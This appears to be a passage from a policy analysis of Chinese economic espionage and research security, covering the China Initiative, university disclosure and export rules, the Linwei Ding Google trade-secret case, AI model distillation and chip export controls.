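Rowe, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examined the court files of eleven professors. Prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage. By her count, eight were convicted, typically of fraud, a tax offence or a false statement, one was acquitted, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two. At the sentencing of one of the eight, Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas, the trial judge said, "This is not an espionage case." An appeals court has since overturned Tao's remaining conviction.

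Rowe offers two explanations for the absence of espionage charges. She suggests that prosecutors brought lesser charges instead because they were easier to prove, in which case some of these professors may have passed on more than the verdicts indicate. Her main explanation is that universities share their work openly, and a laboratory that shows its methods to visitors and publishes its results has few trade secrets. Most of the complaints also came from funders such as the National Institutes of Health rather than from the universities, whereas in industry the company that has lost something usually goes to the FBI itself.

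Investigators can make serious mistakes when they have no owner to consult. In 2015, three years before the initiative, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the interim head of physics at Temple University, accusing him of sending colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a laboratory device he had agreed to keep confidential. The schematics he had sent showed a different, publicly available device. Prosecutors dropped the case, but by then Xi had lost his chairmanship and much of his research funding.

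The FBI's figures suggest a much larger problem. In January 2022 Wray said that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new counterintelligence case about every twelve hours (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). That total includes hacking and company cases. Like the West Coast case files of the early 1990s, it is a count of suspicions, few of which had led to charges.

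### Why the department stopped, and who wants it back

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one name had encouraged a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct related to China or viewed people with ties to the country differently. He also mentioned scientists' complaints that grant-fraud prosecutions were frightening researchers. His division would now supervise such cases. It would weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omitted information mattered, and any connection to national or economic security before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies.

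CSET's *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* quotes the view of Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, that grouping cases like Lieber's under espionage "does more harm than good". Her objection is close to Mattis's complaint that the grains-of-sand model gives investigators no way to rank threats. Lieber lied to federal agents about his ties to China, which is a crime whatever he taught in Wuhan, but it is weak evidence of what the MSS was doing.

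The best survey of the effect on scientists is by Yu Xie and colleagues, who questioned about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the months around the initiative's end. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for the whole population. Even if the true figures were half as large, they would show serious harm from a policy meant to protect American research, since an engineer who leaves for China can legally take everything he knows with him.

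Defenders reply that the initiative made prosecutors pay attention to a neglected threat. The House Republican Conference has called it a vital tool for prioritising cases of theft backed by the Chinese state. Supporters of a 2024 bill to re-create it argued in the Congressional Record (2024) that it would deter new attempts, while Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, called the bill a rehash of a failed programme. Deterrence is a reasonable aim, and disclosure cases can serve it, because a funder can't judge a conflict of interest that it doesn't know about. But deterrence is hard to measure, because a fall in the number of hidden contracts discovered could also mean that researchers had become better at hiding them.

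The House passed that bill in September 2024, but it did not become law, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A year later, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed those instructions in January 2026 after protests from civil rights groups, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), is still pending. It would set up a "CCP Initiative" for six years, with its own budget and an enforcement strategy for non-traditional collectors. The bill cleared committee 14 to 9 in March and has been on the House calendar since June, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us.

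Some lawyers think the China Initiative has been revived without a law. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reports that Fisher saw a large increase in investigations, most of which had not led to charges. Samson (2026), in *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that another lawyer on the panel, Clay Zhu, said the authorities had moved from prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less notice. Both men see the people who hire lawyers, so their accounts are better evidence that the trend exists than of how large it is.

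### What the rules mean for a university AI laboratory

Universities and funding agencies now do most of the everyday work of research security. Senior researchers on federally funded projects must disclose their other posts and sources of research support, including foreign ones. Under the guidance Olsen cited in 2022, they can correct earlier omissions, and he said that doing so voluntarily would count against prosecuting them.

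The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban on participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes serving as key researchers on federal research awards. Universities must certify that their key researchers comply. To count as malign, a programme must have a sponsor that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is on a government list. It must also offer some benefit in return for an objectionable commitment, such as passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers, concealing the arrangement, or signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave.

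A professor who runs an AI laboratory on a National Science Foundation grant can generally still speak at a conference in Beijing, publish with Chinese colleagues and advise Chinese students. She has to disclose a paid visiting chair in Shenzhen, and she can't keep both the chair and the grant if the chair's contract requires her to hide the appointment. This ban mostly doesn't apply to her doctoral students, because agencies usually apply it to the senior people named in a grant. It therefore covers cases like Lieber's but few of the students who are the typical collectors in the grains-of-sand model.

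Export controls affect students more directly. If a laboratory releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the Commerce Department treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Explaining a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese citizen in California can require the same licence as emailing it to Shanghai. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, as are the results of basic and applied research that the university intends to publish without restrictions. The Hoover Institution complained that the presence of a foreign graduate student in a laboratory does not by itself require a licence, and that opposition from universities had defeated an attempt to tighten the rules between 2004 and 2006.

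A Chinese doctoral student in an AI laboratory can normally help to train and analyse a model if the group will publish its methods and results. But if a chip company lends the group unpublished design data under a confidentiality agreement, the professor has to find out whether the data are subject to export controls and, if they are, get a licence or keep them from the student. This rule at least depends on what the person would learn, as well as on their nationality.

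The US government put more pressure on universities in 2026. In August the Pentagon told 30 of them to audit their partnerships with foreign institutions, mostly Chinese, or lose federal funding, as Miller (2026) reported in *Pentagon threatens funding for 30 universities over ties to China*. In October the administration subpoenaed nine universities, including Stanford, over their use of J-1 visas for visiting scholars. ChinaTechNews' *Why Harvard, MIT and 7 other US universities face a federal probe* (2026) describes an inquiry mainly about low pay, but also about allegations that sensitive research was exposed. Vice President JD Vance said that J-1 holders made up 61 percent of researchers on federally funded projects at the nine universities, but the administration did not explain how it had calculated the figure.

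### Two meanings of "non-traditional collector"

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, applied the theory to AI research at Stanford. *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* alleged that the MSS uses civilians, especially students in AI and robotics, to report on methods, software and how laboratories work. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen students, professors and China experts, most of them anonymously. An unnamed expert told them that a "select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students report to the Party, and an unnamed Chinese national said that many have handlers.

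Their most detailed case is a man who called himself Charles Chen and posed online as a Stanford student. He approached students, nearly all of them women researching China, and offered to pay for one of them to visit Beijing. Experts who helped her thought he probably worked for the MSS. If so, he was an intelligence officer, or an officer's agent, looking for a source, much as Chinese intelligence had found Glenn Duffie Shriver through an essay contest. The case does little to support the claim about AI laboratories, because Chen was not a student and the woman he invited to Beijing was not an AI researcher.

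The other named case, that of Chen Song, is weaker than the Review suggested. Prosecutors charged Chen, a visiting researcher, with hiding her links to the Chinese army to get a visa. The Review called this the only well-known espionage incident that Stanford has acknowledged, but the charges were for visa fraud and related offences, and prosecutors dropped them in July 2021. The article's claims about the China Scholarship Council are the easiest to check. The council is a state body that funds an estimated 15 percent of Chinese students in America. Experts told the Review that the students it funds must send regular reports on their research to Chinese diplomats. Those reports would give the state a good picture of who works on what without any theft.

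Stanford said it took national security seriously and was looking into the report. The Review added a note that "Charles Chen" was the name of a fictitious profile and did not refer to any current or former student. The sources' anonymity is understandable, since they feared for their careers and for their relatives in China, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether "handler" meant an MSS officer, a consular official or the organiser of a student association.

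The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) used the same term in a counterintelligence bulletin in April 2026, but defined it differently. It described a non-traditional collector as someone who does not deal directly with a foreign spy service, for instance by taking its instructions, training or money, but who acquires technology or information that supports a foreign government's goals. The collector may be an American citizen and may not realise what they are doing.

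By that definition, a student who takes instructions from an MSS handler is an agent, however unskilled, and not a non-traditional collector. Students who send reports to a consulate to keep their scholarships could qualify as non-traditional collectors if they pass on sensitive information, because a consulate is not in itself an intelligence service. The Review put both groups under one heading. The House bill would do the same, since it defines a non-traditional collector as anyone who is not an intelligence professional but collects for a foreign government's benefit. Its definition would include Kuo Tai-Shen, the Louisiana furniture salesman whom Chinese military intelligence directed for years.

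The difference affects who should act. A collector without a handler leaves no covert messages for the FBI to find, and the people who control access to the files are best placed to notice him. ODNI's own examples fit this description. One is an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship who copied thousands of files on missile-detection technology and had applied to Chinese talent programmes. He did not need many other collectors to do this, and he left enough evidence for a guilty plea.

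Neither definition helps a university pick out a collector from a list of names. An invented example, in which only the Review's figure of 1,129 Chinese students is real, shows why. Suppose 5 of them are collectors, and the university has a check that catches 80 percent of collectors and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 4 of the collectors and about 56 of the other 1,124 students, so only one in fifteen flagged students would be a collector. If 1 percent of the students were collectors, the share Eftimiades once guessed, the check would catch about 9 of the 11 collectors and still flag about 56 students who were not.

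A better check would look for conduct that is rare among innocent students, such as copying large numbers of files from projects they don't work on. If it wrongly flagged one innocent student in a thousand and still caught 80 percent of collectors, it would flag the same 4 collectors and about one innocent student. It would probably miss a student who copies nothing but tells the consulate what the laboratory is working on.

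## AI companies, model copying and chip controls, 2022 to 2026

AI companies hold several kinds of secrets, and only some are worth stealing a little at a time. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divided these secrets into trained models, algorithms, training data and hardware. Helen Toner runs CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

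A trained model is stored as its weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the researchers, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. Toner put the file for a leading model at several terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, four terabytes would take almost four days to copy. Several thieves could each copy part of the file, but the parts would be of little use until nearly all of them had been collected. This differs from the beach story, in which every grain adds to what China knows.

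Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished know-how about designing and training models, are much smaller. Toner said they are often a few sentences, perhaps only one, and frequently move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. They resemble what Paul Moore thought Chinese hosts wanted from visiting physicists. But a tourist would be no use for collecting them, because the listener has to know which sentence matters.

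Training data can be collected in pieces, since half a dataset is still useful, but thieves may not need to collect it that way. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes, about the size of a large model's weights, in a single break-in at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. In 2023 another attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner attributed neither theft to China. Professional hackers who target AI research, such as the group Google calls UNC6508, don't need students or conference guests to collect it for them.

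Toner considered chip designs the most sensitive hardware secrets, but thought they would be of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The best-documented theft from an AI company so far also concerned hardware.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying text from internal files into the notes application on his work laptop on May 21, 2022. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, and continued doing so for almost a year. The government says he took 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, or some 25 documents a week, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical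 of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as confidential trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, began emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The offer was about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, accepted Zhisuan, and that November a MiraclePlus affiliate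 agreed to invest in return for 7 percent of the company. Ding did not tell Google about either Rongshu or Zhisuan. He wrote in a document for Zhisuan's chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

The Chinese state appears late in the indictment. In November 2023 Ding circulated slides that cited government policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A company memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. At the trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* seems to describe this work as helping one with an AI supercomputer and the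 other with custom chips.

FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

### Two offences and one theft

Prosecutors charged Ding with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years and a $5 million fine, and the government must also prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

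Ding tried to have the espionage counts dismissed before the trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require it to, as Courthouse News reported. An engineer who acts entirely on his own can therefore commit economic espionage, and a conviction for it is poor evidence that anyone in China gave him a task. (At a hearing in April 2025 Chhabria nevertheless said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.)

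In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, his lawyer had told jurors that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, and that the government was asking the jury to speculate. An FBI official said after the verdict that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

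In June Chhabria refused Ding a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that Ding had argued that prosecutors removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race, but that the judge found their other reasons credible. Chhabria was more worried about the espionage counts, because Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023 and the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors answered that he could have had the plan from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

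On August 20 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, he wrote in the order, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

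The ruling depended partly on how prosecutors argued their case, and Ding's own lawyer said "a few sentences" at the trial could have fixed the problem with the dates. The point about money is also open to dispute, since someone who sells a government a supercomputer presumably knows the government will benefit. The Justice Department is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his remaining convictions too.

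On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on whether the fine was $2,500 (Amy Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) or $25,000 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026), but either amount is small compared with the maximum.

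Some descriptions of the case from before August are now wrong or misleading. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, which is no longer correct. Toner told the Senate that Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That is still literally true, because the Act covers both economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many readers will take it to mean that he spied for China.

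Ding's case best fits the third account of who is behind a theft, that the thief acted in the hope of a reward. Ding found an incubator, pitched his own company to investors and applied to the talent programme after he had the documents. Direction by a company is possible, since he kept uploading for more than ten months after Rongshu's first email about the job. But he had started about three weeks before that email, and the indictment doesn't allege that Rongshu asked for the files. Direction by an intelligence service fits worst, because the indictment names no intelligence officer and describes no request from one.

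ODNI would probably still call Ding a non-traditional collector, because AI computing is plainly among the Chinese state's goals. But a conviction for economic espionage depends on what the thief intended or knew, so official counts of collectors will always include people whom no court would convict of that crime.

He was also only one man, and he had almost a year. If the files are sand, Ding filled a bucket.

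### Sanctions instead of convictions

Criminal cases against state-linked defendants are hard to prove and to finish. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic-espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, argued that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result and pointed to civil lawsuits and trade measures as alternatives.

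In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus under a law covering significant theft of American trade secrets. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said that Ding had stolen for his own benefit and that of Chinese technology companies, which is close to what the judge had found. It accused MiraclePlus of giving financial or other support connected with the theft. A seed investment is evidence of that support, but it doesn't establish that the investor ordered the theft.

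China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This denial is too broad, at least for Zhisuan, whose founder told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying Google's technology.

### Sixteen million questions

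Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In 2015, Google researchers described a form of it that transfers what a large model has learned to a smaller one, and Google still uses distillation to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Today a developer often just sends a strong model many prompts and trains on the answers. Academics do this too, mostly without objection. American companies object when someone uses their models' outputs to build a competing product, which their terms of service forbid.

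OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese firms were distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach. The judgement that these exchanges were distillation is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with all three firms.

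Distillation resembles the grains-of-sand model more closely than anything else in the model's history. A single chatbot answer is worth almost nothing, but 16 million of them, collected and assembled, make a useful dataset. The people involved do not fit the model, however. If Anthropic is right, three companies directed the collection and used the accounts as tools, and their professional engineers knew what they wanted. Showing that the Chinese state directed it would take further evidence, such as an instruction or a contract from a ministry. The White House took up the accusation in April 2026, which made distillation a matter between governments but did not settle who had ordered it.

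How much China gained from distillation is also unclear. Toner told the Senate that distillation can't copy a whole model but lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training. She thought it gave Chinese companies at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they follow American ones so quickly. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative.

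Using a service against its terms is a breach of contract, but it is not obviously theft if the customer paid for the answers. Toner thought recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

One account with 670 exchanges isn't worth investigating, which is the same difficulty Harry Godfrey of the FBI saw with small-scale collectors. AI companies have to find accounts that belong together, perhaps through a shared payment method or the same pattern of prompts. Stricter filters will also catch legitimate customers. Toner therefore preferred that companies share intelligence about threats and get help with monitoring misuse in general, which would also work against fraud and hacking.

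### Chips in small lots

Finished AI chips are the other thing that can be gathered in small quantities, because they are interchangeable and each adds the same amount of computing power. The United States restricts the export of some of the best, so a buyer in China who cannot order them openly has a reason to use intermediaries, as Chinese buyers of restricted equipment did in the cases Nicholas Eftimiades categorized in the 1990s.

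Many small purchases can add up to a large one without a central plan. Suppose a Chinese data centre wants 8,000 controlled chips and gets them through 100 traders who each bought 80. The data centre may have placed 100 orders, or it may have let traders know that it would pay well above the normal price, and they bought the chips without knowing of one another. Customs officers would see much the same shipments in both cases. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know whether the traders had a customer, and the customer's money, before they bought. Even proof of a single buyer would show only that a company wanted chips, unless the buyer was a state body or was acting for one.

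A company can also rent time on a chip in a foreign data centre instead of importing one. In November 2026 the US government brought such remote access to advanced chips under its licensing rules. A rental is easier to trace than a smuggled chip, because the data centre has a contract and can measure how much computing the customer uses. A customer could still hide by dividing the work among many small tenants, which would give the data centre the same problem Anthropic had with the 24,000 accounts.

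### Who should be allowed to see what

An AI company can screen people by nationality, limit everyone's access, or rely more on the FBI. The Ding case is useful evidence because the indictment describes Google's precautions in detail. Prosecutors had a reason to describe them favourably, since the law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Google logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to people whose work required them, and cut back network access for employees travelling to China. These measures did not stop Ding for the first year and a half. His job entitled him to the documents, and copying them through the notes application helped him avoid immediate detection. Google did not notice until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement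 saying he had deleted everything.

Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Its staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Google could have run that search on the day it first questioned him. Staff also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was abroad. An alert for large transfers to personal accounts would have worked on any employee, and so would a rule requiring a check of all earlier uploads after the first suspicious one.

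A ban on Chinese citizens in sensitive jobs would also have kept Ding out, along with every innocent Chinese engineer at Google, but it would not have stopped an American citizen with the same plan. It would protect algorithmic secrets especially badly, because it could push the researchers who know them to a Chinese competitor, and their old employer would also lose their future work. The survey of scientists taken around the end of the China Initiative suggests this risk is real.

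Limits on access for all staff make most sense for model weights, because few employees need to copy the whole file and a company can watch the handful of places from which several terabytes might leave. Toner cited a 2024 analysis by the RAND research institute that found many improvements AI companies could make immediately, although resisting the most capable attackers would take large investments over a longer period. The same limits hinder research when applied to training methods, since researchers who can't discuss what worked will repeat one another's failures.

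Working more closely with the FBI helps companies most against hackers and recruited agents, because a company can't trace the people directing them. Ding apparently had no controller. The FBI was still useful after Google identified him because it could get warrants for his home and private accounts, which Google could not. Google would have had to check its own logs sooner to report him earlier.

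Secrecy can also hide risks from outsiders, a problem Toner raised with the senators. She wanted companies to tell governments or outside auditors about their models' dangerous capabilities, their safety measures and how far AI is automating their own research, and she supported legal protection for employees who report risks. Little of this information overlaps with the secrets a competitor would want. A company can restrict access to its model weights and still publish its safety tests, but it could also use the fear of Chinese theft as an excuse to withhold them.

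Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual-property law, argued in testimony to Congress in 2026 that the focus on theft has not made the United States more competitive. The Ding case gives his argument some support, because American authorities spent more than two years on one engineer, whose start-up planned to copy a platform that Google has kept improving since he left.
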